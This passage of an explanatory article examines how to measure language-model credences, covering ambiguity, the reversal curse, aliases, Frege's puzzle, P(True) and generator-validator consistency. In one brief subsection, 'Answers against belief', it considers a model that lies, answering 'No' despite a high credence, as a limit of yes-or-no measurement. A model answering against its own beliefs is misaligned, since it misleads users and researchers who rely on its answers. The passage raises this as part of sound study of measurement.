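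Suppose two models both name Tbilisi for the country, but one always names Atlanta for the state and the other always names Savannah. The overall distribution is 0.5 for Tbilisi and 0.25 each for Atlanta and Savannah, with an entropy of 1.04. The residual part is 0, because each model gives a single answer with probability 1 once the reading is fixed. The specification part is 0.69 and the epistemic part is 0.35. With only one model, the epistemic part is 0 and the formula reduces to that of Hou and colleagues.

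The decomposition also works with other measures of loss. If the loss is the chance of a wrong answer, specification uncertainty is the expected gain in accuracy from knowing what the user meant. In the table above, the best single answer has a probability of 0.45. Given the reading, the best answer has an average probability of 0.85, so specification uncertainty is 0.40.

Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on 1,971 AmbigQA questions, 1,141 of them labelled ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarified versions of each question, and each model in the ensembles gave ten answers to each version. Two of the ensembles consisted of fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma 4 model, and the third contained four different models. The table gives the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions, where 0.5 is chance.

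| Uncertainty score | Gemma E2B | Gemma E4B | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Residual | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Epistemic | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Total, without clarifications | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that uncertainty about the original question did not indicate whether it was ambiguous. Specification uncertainty did better but still ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly. Some of these errors may come from labels that count different levels of detail as ambiguity, as Lee and colleagues found.

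On the 830 unambiguous questions, residual uncertainty detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.72 for the three ensembles. Total uncertainty without clarifications did better, at 0.84, 0.84 and 0.77. Separating the readings therefore helped to find ambiguous questions but not wrong answers to unambiguous ones.

The clarifications may also have given the models new information. They raised the accuracy of the Gemma E2B ensemble from 21.7% to 32.0% on ambiguous questions, but also from 22.5% to 32.7% on unambiguous ones, which supposedly needed no clarification. Averaging over five versions of a question may itself improve accuracy. But the prompt also required GPT-5.6 Luna to base any added conditions on real-world facts, which could have given the smaller models clues. If so, their answer probabilities reflect those clues as well as what they had learned in training.

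The method also groups the answers from all readings, so it doesn't separate identical strings that express different propositions. Clay Matthews and his son of the same name were both linebackers. If a model answered "linebacker" with probability 1 for the son and 0.6 for the father, the average of 0.8 would not be its credence about either man. Combining the answers makes sense for deciding whether to ask the user which man they mean, because the best answer is the same for both, but estimating credences requires keeping the two probabilities separate.

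### Which reading the model had

Vashurin and colleagues point out that answers alone cannot show how much uncertainty comes from ambiguity. Suppose two models both answer the question about Georgia's capital with "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" half the time. One alternates between reading "Georgia" as the country and as the state, and gives the correct capital for each. The other always reads it as the country but splits its probability evenly between the two cities. Telling them apart requires information about the possible readings, which in these experiments came from a separate model or from people. The estimate of ambiguity will be too low if the set of readings is incomplete and too high if it includes implausible ones.

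Even with a perfect list of readings, testing a model on each one would show only how it answers clearer questions, not which reading it used to answer the unclear one. Asking it afterwards whether "Georgia" meant the country or the state doesn't establish this either, since the model might select a reading only when it answers the follow-up.

When a model answers directly, identical answers may not differ in meaning. If two runs start from the same prompt and produce "Georgia" as their first token, the network has done the same computation in both, apart from tiny numerical differences. Nothing inside the model at that point could make one run mean the country and the other the state. The wrestler example avoids this problem only because different reasoning came before the two answers.

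Whether "Georgia" expresses a definite proposition in such a case depends on what fixes a word's reference. According to the encyclopedia's article on names, a speaker who knows of two people called Zera Yacob, a philosopher and an Ethiopian emperor, plausibly can't use the name properly without having one of them in mind. If the same is true of models, the answer of a model that has neither Georgia in mind expresses no definite proposition, and the probability of the string is not a credence in any proposition.

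Other theories rely less on the speaker's mind. Howard Wettstein held that the reference of a word such as "that" depends on the cues a competent, attentive listener would reasonably take the speaker to be using, whereas Kaplan came to think that the speaker's intention fixes it. Applied to names, Wettstein's view would allow "Georgia" to refer to the country in a conversation about the Caucasus, whatever happened inside the model.

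Shared assumptions could also determine which proposition a string expresses, but on one common view these assumptions are the participants' beliefs about the world and about each other's beliefs. On that view, using them to interpret a model's answer would require already knowing some of the model's beliefs.

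## Knowledge that depends on word order and on names

Suppose a model answers "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" 80% of the time, counting every wording, but answers "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" with "Tom Cruise" only 1% of the time. Both answers state the same family relationship, so the two probabilities can't both be the model's credence in it. Counting more wordings of either answer wouldn't remove the difference. The model may not have a single state that underlies both answers and that a credence could describe.

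### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short documents about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Inventing the celebrities let them control whether the model saw the name or the description first. One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another 30 always put the description first. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. A third set gave facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

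The largest GPT-3 answered new questions correctly at these rates:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on credence. After giving a model a description, they compared the log probability it assigned to the right name with the log probability it assigned to a random name from the training data. A model with a weak belief should make the right name somewhat more probable, even if it never gives that name as its top answer. The researchers found no detectable difference at any model size. They caution that this doesn't directly test what a model has deduced, because models are trained to predict what people would write.

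The result is a failure even as text prediction. Writers often vary the order of a statement, so "A is B" in one document makes "B is A" more likely in another. A good predictor would learn this pattern and raise the probability of the reversed sentence. The models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt. GPT-4, for example, correctly infers "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B". The problem arises with facts that the model has to retrieve from its weights.

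Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. It identified their parents 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

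Failing to reverse a sentence is not always an error. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, "Paris is a city" doesn't make "Paris" the right way to complete "A city is". The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each one is meant to fit a single person.

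### Why one direction does not give the other

A joint probability can be split up in either order:

$$P(a, b) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a) = P(b)\,P(a \mid b)$$

A system that stored the joint probability of each name and description could calculate both conditional probabilities. Next-token training doesn't require this. If one of the two, $a$, always comes before the other, $b$, in the text, training raises $P(b \mid a)$ and may leave $P(a \mid b)$ unchanged.

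Lv, Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) using GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks from the text on both sides. They trained it on sentences about invented people that put the name first, then asked it for the name. After next-token training, both sizes of GLM scored 0%. After training to fill in blanks, the smaller model scored 88% and the larger one 74%.

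For a very simple network, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that training in one direction leaves the other unlearned. Their one-layer transformer stores associations in a grid of weights, with one cell for each pairing of a name in the question with a name in the answer. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises the cell that leads from "Alice" to "Bob". A different cell leads from "Bob" to "Alice", and training leaves it equal to the cells that lead from "Bob" to every other wife $a'$:

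$$\text{logit}(\text{Alice} \mid \text{Bob's wife}) - \text{logit}(a' \mid \text{Bob's wife}) = 0$$

The right name is then exactly as probable as any other wife's name, much as Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3. The proof fixes the attention weights and assumes that "husband" and "wife" have opposite vectors, so it illustrates how the reversal curse can arise but doesn't show that large models work this way.

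Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the network forms one representation of a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, but doesn't connect the two. People who read about "the city that held the 2024 Summer Olympics" and about the centre of the French Revolution connect both descriptions to Paris, and Wang and Sun think transformers often lack such a link.

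To support this, they trained ordinary transformers on facts that represented each person with a single unique vector instead of a name made of tokens. Given many other facts in both directions, these models learned to reverse new ones. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98. The architecture can therefore learn reversal when it doesn't have to link a name in the question to the same name in the answer.

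### Repairing the second direction

The most direct remedy is to train on text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train the model on each document twice, once as written and once backwards. Names have to stay intact, so a sentence that ends "in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes one that begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". The model learns the backward text as if it were a second language, and some of what it learns carries over to ordinary text.

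On the invented celebrities, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at naming the person described from 0% to 89.7%. Reversing random chunks of text instead of whole names raised it to 99.0%. The gains were smaller for real celebrities. A model with 1.4 billion parameters named the right child within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% after ordinary training on the same amount of text.

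Even after reverse training on invented biographies, a model could almost never name a person from the birth date alone, though it could do so from all six details about 99% of the time. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes after all the other details in the reversed text, so the model learns to predict it from those details together.

Ma and colleagues leave the text in its normal order and add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In their simple network, these sentences force the weights to link each name to itself, and the simplest weights that do so also contain the reverse association. In a real billion-parameter model, the method raised success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%. The added sentences are tautologies, so they give no evidence about who married whom. If the answer probabilities were credences, the model's credence about who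 Bob's wife is would have changed without any evidence.

A model that answers correctly in both directions may still not store the two as one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models that had learned to reverse facts through training to reconstruct masked words. They compared the models' activations at the point of answering a forward question with those at the point of answering its reverse. If both answers drew on one representation, the activations should be close together, but they were far apart.

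A model's representations of a fact and its reversal could still be linked by a fixed step, as "king" and "queen" are in some word embeddings. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between separate facts. When the language model was trained with one method, the classifier couldn't tell a reversal from a change to an unrelated fact. With the other method, it mostly confused reversals with changes to a different fact about the same subject. The model also failed completely at reversal when training never required it to predict the first name from the rest of the sentence. The results suggest that the model stores a fact and its reversal as separate entries, though the classifier would miss a nonlinear link.

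Whether this matters depends on what a credence is. On the behaviourist view, two entries that produce matching answers can count as one credence, because only behaviour has to be consistent. On the mentalist view, they are two states that happen to agree, and further training might change one without the other.

### Producing an answer and recognizing it

A model that can't produce a name may still pick it from a list. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned chat models on the same kind of invented celebrities and asked for the name that fits a description, first as an open question and then with four options. Llama 3 8B got these scores, where the open answers are marked by how many words of the right answer they contain:

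| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The second row is stranger. After training with the description first, the model nearly always produced the right name when asked directly, but when the prompt included the name, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Lin and colleagues explain both rows by models' tendency to start recall from names. When asked to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option, models usually began with a name, even if the question gave only a description. After name-first training, a model can recall the description for each name on the list and compare it with the question. It can't do this after description-first training, because it can't recall the descriptions from the names. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed an underwater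 symphony, but attributed it to Xavier Pendleton, another name on the list.

This makes it hard to say what the model's credence is. After name-first training, an open question would measure it as near zero and a multiple-choice question as fairly high. After description-first training, the results are reversed, so neither format can be the more reliable measure in general.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in newer models. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things. A direct question gives the thing the article mentions first and asks for the second, and a reverse question does the opposite. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts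 when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

The training text of a large model probably states many of these facts in both orders, whereas facts about the invented celebrities appeared in only one. These figures therefore don't show that newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in one order. Wording seemed to matter little, though. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 104 tests between questions that closely followed the article and more natural versions.

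Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model could instead work forwards from each name on the list to find the one that fits, even if it has stored nothing in the reverse direction. Reasoning might help similarly, by letting the model generate candidates and check each one. On either explanation, the model has information about the proposition that its direct answer to the reverse question doesn't reflect.

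### Other names for the same thing

Changing a name can also change a model's answer, even when the word order stays the same. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about 14,672 facts. Each question was asked using the title of a Wikipedia article and at least one other name for the same thing. The other names came from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send readers who type "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*.

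Pythia-12B, an open base model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave actor for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Sometimes the less familiar name worked better. The model gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly gave soccer for Pepillo II, another name for the same man. Across the 13 models, small changes in spelling or punctuation seldom affected whether the answer was right. Aliases and abbreviations had a much larger effect, and initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult.

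However, what a model learns about something under one name seems to carry over partly to its other names. Nishida and colleagues counted how often the training text of several open models mentioned each person or thing, both in total and under each name. If the facts under one name were independent of the rest, only the frequency of that name should matter. But for Pythia-12B, accuracy was still weakly related to total frequency after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question, with a partial correlation of 0.14. Accuracy was also weakly related to the frequency of that name after they controlled for total frequency, with a partial correlation of 0.07.

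Much less knowledge carries over between languages, at least in a small model. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. Any knowledge of these facts in Persian therefore had to come from English. The model chose among five similar answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

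The model got 39.9% of the facts right in Persian when it had got them right in English, and 24.4% when it had got them wrong, so some knowledge carried over. When the Persian text was complete, the figure was 59.7%. The model had only 572 million parameters, and English and Persian use different scripts, so other models and pairs of languages may do better.

Larger models can also recall some facts more easily in one language than in another. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on facts that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Letting the models reason in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. Having them first consider where the fact came from, and then reason in a language of their choice, raised it by 15 points without using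 more compute. On more widely known facts, the gains were 7 and 16 points. The models therefore had information that they often failed to use when answering in the language of the question.

Some differences in recall between languages come from how the questions are worded. Russian Wikidata lists Tolstoy as "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", surname first, which sounds bureaucratic in a sentence. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found that such variations in names affected recall less than the fluency of the whole question did. A low probability in one language may therefore partly reflect an awkward prompt.

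### Hesperus and Phosphorus

People, too, can believe something about a thing under one name and doubt it under another. Ancient Greek astronomers called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, but both are the planet Venus. Someone who hasn't learned this can be certain that Hesperus is visible tonight while doubting that Phosphorus is, and few would call this irrational. The philosopher Gottlob Frege made the example famous.

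The case is a problem for the view that a proposition consists only of the things and properties it is about. On that view, "Hesperus is visible tonight" and "Phosphorus is visible tonight" express the same proposition, so the stargazer has two credences in one proposition and breaks the axioms of probability. David Chalmers uses such cases in *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011) to argue that the objects of credence are not propositions of this sort.

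Chalmers proposes that a credence attaches to a set of scenarios, where a scenario is roughly a way the world might turn out that reasoning alone can't rule out. Without looking at the sky, nobody can rule out that the evening star and the morning star are different bodies, so in some scenarios one is visible tonight and the other isn't. "The evening star is visible tonight" and "The morning star is visible tonight" therefore correspond to different sets of scenarios, and a rational person can have a different credence in each.

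A model that gives different answers about David Guetta and Jack Back could be in the stargazer's position. How large a difference this excuses depends on how strongly the model doubts that they are the same person. If Guetta is a DJ and Jack Back is Guetta, then Jack Back is a DJ. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the credences that Guetta and Jack Back are DJs, and let $q$ be the credence that they are the same person. The axioms then require:

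$$|p - p'| \leq 1 - q$$

If a coherent model has a credence of 0.9 that Guetta is a DJ and 0.95 that Guetta is Jack Back, it must have a credence of at least 0.85 that Jack Back is a DJ. If its credence that Jack Back is a DJ is only 0.1, and it still has a credence of 0.9 that Guetta is a DJ, its credence that Guetta is Jack Back can be at most 0.2.

Testing whether a model's conflicting answers are coherent requires asking it whether the two names refer to the same thing, as well as asking about the two facts. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names referred to the same thing, and its accuracy was only modest. Many of its conflicting answers may therefore be coherent, though they would not be if the model firmly treated the two names as referring to the same thing.

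The same doubt applies to class probabilities here as in the case of the model that treated 100 °C and 212 °F as different temperatures. If a model treats "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", Pelé's full name, as two players, the sum of the two answers' probabilities isn't its credence that Pelé scored a goal.

### How far the excuse reaches

Frege's puzzle can also arise between languages. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a Frenchman named Pierre believes that "Londres" is pretty, later moves to an ugly part of London, and concludes that London is not pretty, without realizing that London is Londres. Oji and colleagues' model resembles Pierre because it had never seen its test subjects' names in Persian sentences and had little basis for connecting them with the English ones. This explanation fits Diskind and colleagues' models less well. They could translate a question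 into another language, answer it and translate the answer back, so they were able to treat the two versions as the same question, but they could still answer them differently.

Reversed word order does not excuse a difference in credence. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" and "The first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova" contain the same name and description. No scenario makes one true and the other false, so they have the same object of credence both on Chalmers's account and on the view he rejects. There is no further identity to doubt, so $q$ is 1 and the two credences must be equal.

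A better defence is that failing to recall something is different from doubting it. Golovneva and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could give the next line of the American national anthem but not the previous one, and many people who know the song by heart would also struggle to recite it backwards. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognize it at once, and may never have doubted the fact. If models are like this, their credence could be the same in both directions, but the probability of the answer to a reverse question would not measure it.

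This defence works better for GPT-5, which recalls most facts in either direction, than for the models trained on invented celebrities. Given only the description, those models assigned the right name no more probability than a random one, so their outputs showed no sign of the fact until the question included the name. A yes-or-no question such as "Is Daphne Barrington the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?" contains both the name and the description, so the model can start from whichever one it learned first.

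## Asking the model whether a statement is true

A yes-or-no question puts the whole proposition in the prompt, so the model's answer only has to affirm or deny it. Nearly all answers to "Is Paris the capital of France?" begin with "Yes" or "No", so nobody has to collect differently worded answers or decide which ones mean the same thing.

Asking about each proposition separately also means that propositions that can be true together no longer have to share probability. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of noble gases. A model asked to name one will rarely answer "oganesson", but asked whether each of the seven is a noble gas, it can answer "Yes" with a probability near 1. The "Yes" answers to "Was she born in Paris?" and "Was she born in France?" also get separate probabilities, so a model that usually answers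 "Paris" when asked where she was born can still be more confident that she was born in France.

### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic presented an early and influential version of the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They wanted to know whether a model could judge each answer on its own, since a multiple-choice test only requires it to compare the options. Their prompt gives a question, such as who was the first US president, and a proposed answer, such as George Washington, then asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is called P(True). As in multiple-choice tests, a preference for one letter can distort this probability.

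They first tried this on answers that people had written, using base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each question appeared once with the right answer and once with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

Next, the models did a harder task, judging their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, programming tasks and other tests. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Twenty worked examples helped, mainly by improving calibration rather than the separation between right and wrong answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were then much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own answers lie close to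 the border between those it would label true and those it would label false.

Showing the model more of its own samples also helped, especially with short answers. For a question about the third US president, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, then ask whether "James Monroe" is right. But Jefferson appears twice in this list and Monroe once, so P(True) depends partly on the frequencies of the sampled answers and is no longer a separate measure of credence.

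### Three bridge principles

A rule is still needed to turn the probabilities of the replies into a credence. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the first word of its reply to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?":

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.60 |
| Other affirmations, such as "yes", "Sure" and "Absolutely" | 0.12 |
| No | 0.07 |
| Other denials | 0.01 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
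| Unlikely | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.06 |

Keeling and Street consider three bridge principles. In the formulas, $s_X$ is a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny the proposition $X$. The simple bridge principle uses only the word "Yes":

$$cr(X) = P(\text{Yes} \mid s_X)$$

This gives a credence of 0.60. It is too low, because "Absolutely" affirms the proposition just as "Yes" does. The additive bridge principle therefore sums over the set $A$ of all affirmations:

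$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s_X)$$

The credence rises to 0.72. But the model also gives some probability to words that are neither affirmations nor denials, such as "triangle", and that probability counts against the proposition as if it were doubt. The normalised bridge principle leaves such words out by dividing by the total for affirmations and denials, where $D$ is the set of denials:

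$$cr(X) = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s_X)}{\sum_{t \in A} P(t \mid s_X) + \sum_{t \in D} P(t \mid s_X)}$$

In the example, this is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90.

Keeling and Street reject all three principles. Hofweber and colleagues, in the November 2025 revision of their paper, defend a definition with the same form as the third, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They ask "Is it the case that $p$?", add up the probabilities of all replies that assent, $as(p)$, and all that dissent, $ds(p)$, and define the credence as:

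$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Their sums include longer replies such as "I couldn't agree more", while Keeling and Street's formulas cover single tokens. Hofweber and colleagues also allow the Yes-No approximation, which counts only "Yes" and "No". Here it gives 0.60 / 0.67, also about 0.90. The method still needs a list of equivalent wordings, but these are ways to say yes and no, so nearly the same list works for every question.

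Hofweber and colleagues find it natural that a model more confident in $p$ will give "Yes" a higher probability. The ratio would then rise with credence but need not equal it. As with the biased coin, training that rewards right answers could teach a model with a credence of 0.7 to say "Yes" every time. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated on three tests, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. At that temperature, a probability of 0.99 for "Yes" against 0.01 for "No" becomes 0.86. The model's answers stay in the same order of confidence, but the definition gives no reason to choose one of these numbers over the other as the credence.

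### Hedged answers

Keeling and Street's first objection to the normalised principle concerns replies such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". The principle includes "Yes" and "No" because they express attitudes towards the proposition, and excludes "triangle" because it doesn't. But "probably" expresses an attitude too, so leaving it out seems arbitrary. Including it is difficult because it itself expresses a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

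Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude hedges. In their view, rationality also requires a model to say that it is certain only if its credence is high. If hedged replies helped to determine the credence, researchers couldn't independently check whether the hedges matched it. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that $p$" as "$p$, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first part is assent.

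This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that the remaining replies give the right credence. Suppose a model replies "Probably not" with probability 0.95, "Yes" with 0.04 and "No" with 0.01. The definition gives the model a credence of 0.80 in a proposition that the model almost always calls improbable.

The problem is small when hedges are rare. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *RankAlign* that most of the probability after their yes-or-no questions went to "Yes" and "No". Hedges matter more for models that answer at length, for which the ratio may reflect only a small part of the distribution.

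### Different wordings of the question

Keeling and Street's second objection is that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can yield different probabilities, although they ask the same thing. Choosing one as the source of the credence would be arbitrary. Hofweber and colleagues always begin with "Is it the case that", but this doesn't settle how to word the proposition that follows or explain why that opening is better than another.

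The wording of the question can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about simple inferences. In one example, models were told that Savir is probably going to be at a party and asked whether it is true that he might be there. The questions came in five main forms, including "Is it correct that" and "Does it follow that", each with a negated version. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between negated questions with the same meaning, such as those with "incorrect" and those with "not correct". Some of this difference may come from real ambiguity, since "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement.

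Averaging over several wordings would give a single number. Keeling and Street mention this option but say that it needs its own justification, and the average would still depend on which wordings someone chose. How much the objection matters depends on how much the probabilities vary across wordings. If every reasonable wording gives between 0.88 and 0.92, the choice of wording makes little difference, and a researcher can report the range. If the probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.9, the objection succeeds, because the definition provides no way to pick one of them as the credence.

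### Answers against belief

The method fails when a model lies. If the model has a high credence in $p$ but answers "No", the definition assigns it a low credence. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and limit their account to "revealed belief", the belief that a model's answers express. They add that it is unclear how to make sense of a model lying at all, because that would require a way to identify its beliefs independently of the text it produces.

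The limit is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the case for treating the ratio as a credence. On the mentalist view, a credence is a state that helps to cause the answer, so the ratio is at best evidence of it, and only if the model is sincere, which the ratio itself can't establish.

The formula also gives a number for any model, including those that may have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally have none, because their internal states function to predict text, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. Training for truthfulness can change the function of those states, which can make them beliefs. So the ratio can be treated as a credence only if there is already good reason to think that the model has beliefs and reports them sincerely.

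### A proposition and its negation

The definition doesn't guarantee that credences in $p$ and not-$p$ sum to 1, because they come from separate prompts and dividing by assent plus dissent normalizes the answers to each prompt separately. In the example, the model assents to "Fincher directed Fight Club" with probability 0.72 and dissents with probability 0.08, for a credence of 0.90. For "Fincher did not direct Fight Club," it might assent with probability 0.24 and dissent with probability 0.56, for a credence of 0.30. The two credences would then sum to 1.2.

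Hofweber and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw. People can have incoherent credences, and if the definition of credence made incoherence impossible, no one could violate the requirements of rationality. They think a model's assent to not-$p$ should be as strong as its dissent from $p$, but they treat this as a standard for rational believers and not as part of what a credence is.

They base the standard on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and truth values, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Lowering both credences in the example by 0.1 makes them coherent and improves the score whether or not Fincher directed the film:

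| Credences in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. A believer that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument to models trained for truthfulness, but not to base models, which learn from texts that contradict one another.

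A definition of credence should allow for incoherence, but apparent incoherence could also come from a coherent model that tends to say "Yes". Suppose the model's credences in a statement and its negation are 0.82 and 0.18, and this tendency doubles the odds of "Yes" for every question. The definition would then give about 0.90 and 0.30, and would treat a measurement error as irrationality in the model.

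### Generating an answer and accepting it

A model may also reject an answer it generated. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) calls a model consistent if it generates an answer and then labels that answer correct.

*RankAlign* extends the comparison to answers that the model is unlikely to give. For each candidate answer, Rodriguez and colleagues compared the odds that the model would generate the answer's first token with the odds that it would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was right. For the small base model Gemma-2-2B, "fruit" was the most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It answered "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, though "mammal" was a fairly improbable completion of "A poodle is a kind of".

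Among right answers, the correlation between the two log odds was 0.55 for naming categories, 0.33 for synonyms, 0.19 for trivia and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage. On the trivia questions, the first token of the right answer was among the model's 100 most probable tokens 88.6% of the time, but the model accepted only 63.7% of the right answers. At least 24.9% of the right answers therefore had a first token in the top 100 but were rejected.

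Newer models more often accept answers that they fail to generate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. So for at least 30% of the games, it accepted the right score but didn't give it. If its judgments of the right and false scores are independent, it would also accept both for about 10% of games, which is incoherent because a game has only one final score.

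Training on new facts can produce the same conflict. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and then trained them on versions with a different answer. When asked for the answer, the models gave only the new one, but they accepted both in yes-or-no questions. Summing over answers would suggest near certainty in the new answer, while the yes-or-no questions would suggest high confidence in both. Accepting both can be coherent, since a disease can have two cures. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a weaker form of the effect with weekly music charts, where only one song can hold each rank. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the rank in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten.

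### When the two methods should agree

Some of the difference between generating and accepting is no inconsistency at all, because synonyms and other right answers compete for probability only when the model generates. In their 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues work out how the two probabilities would be related in an ideal model that generates only answers it considers right. For any answer $y$:

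$$P(\text{generate } y) = P(y \text{ is right}) \times S(y)$$

Here $P(y \text{ is right})$ is the model's credence that the answer $y$ is right, and $S(y)$ is the average probability that it chooses $y$ when it considers $y$ right. If the model is certain that helium and oganesson are noble gases, but chooses helium with probability 0.4 and oganesson with probability 0.001, it generates them at those rates but accepts both with probability 1 when asked whether each is right.

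The formula also shows when summing answers should work. If a question has exactly one right answer, an ideal model that considers some wording right will always choose among the wordings of that answer. Their values of $S$ then sum to 1, so the class probability equals the credence. If there are seven right answers, the total for all wordings of "oganesson" is still far below 1.

$S(y)$ is hard to measure, so Rodriguez and colleagues also ask the model for a wrong answer and divide the probability of $y$ after the normal prompt by its probability after this one. Like the baseline in domain conditional PMI, this should roughly cancel how common the answer is. The table gives the correlation between the log probability of generating an answer and the log odds of accepting it, before and after two corrections:

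| Task | Uncorrected | Divided by probability as a wrong answer | Divided by probability without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Writing programs | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
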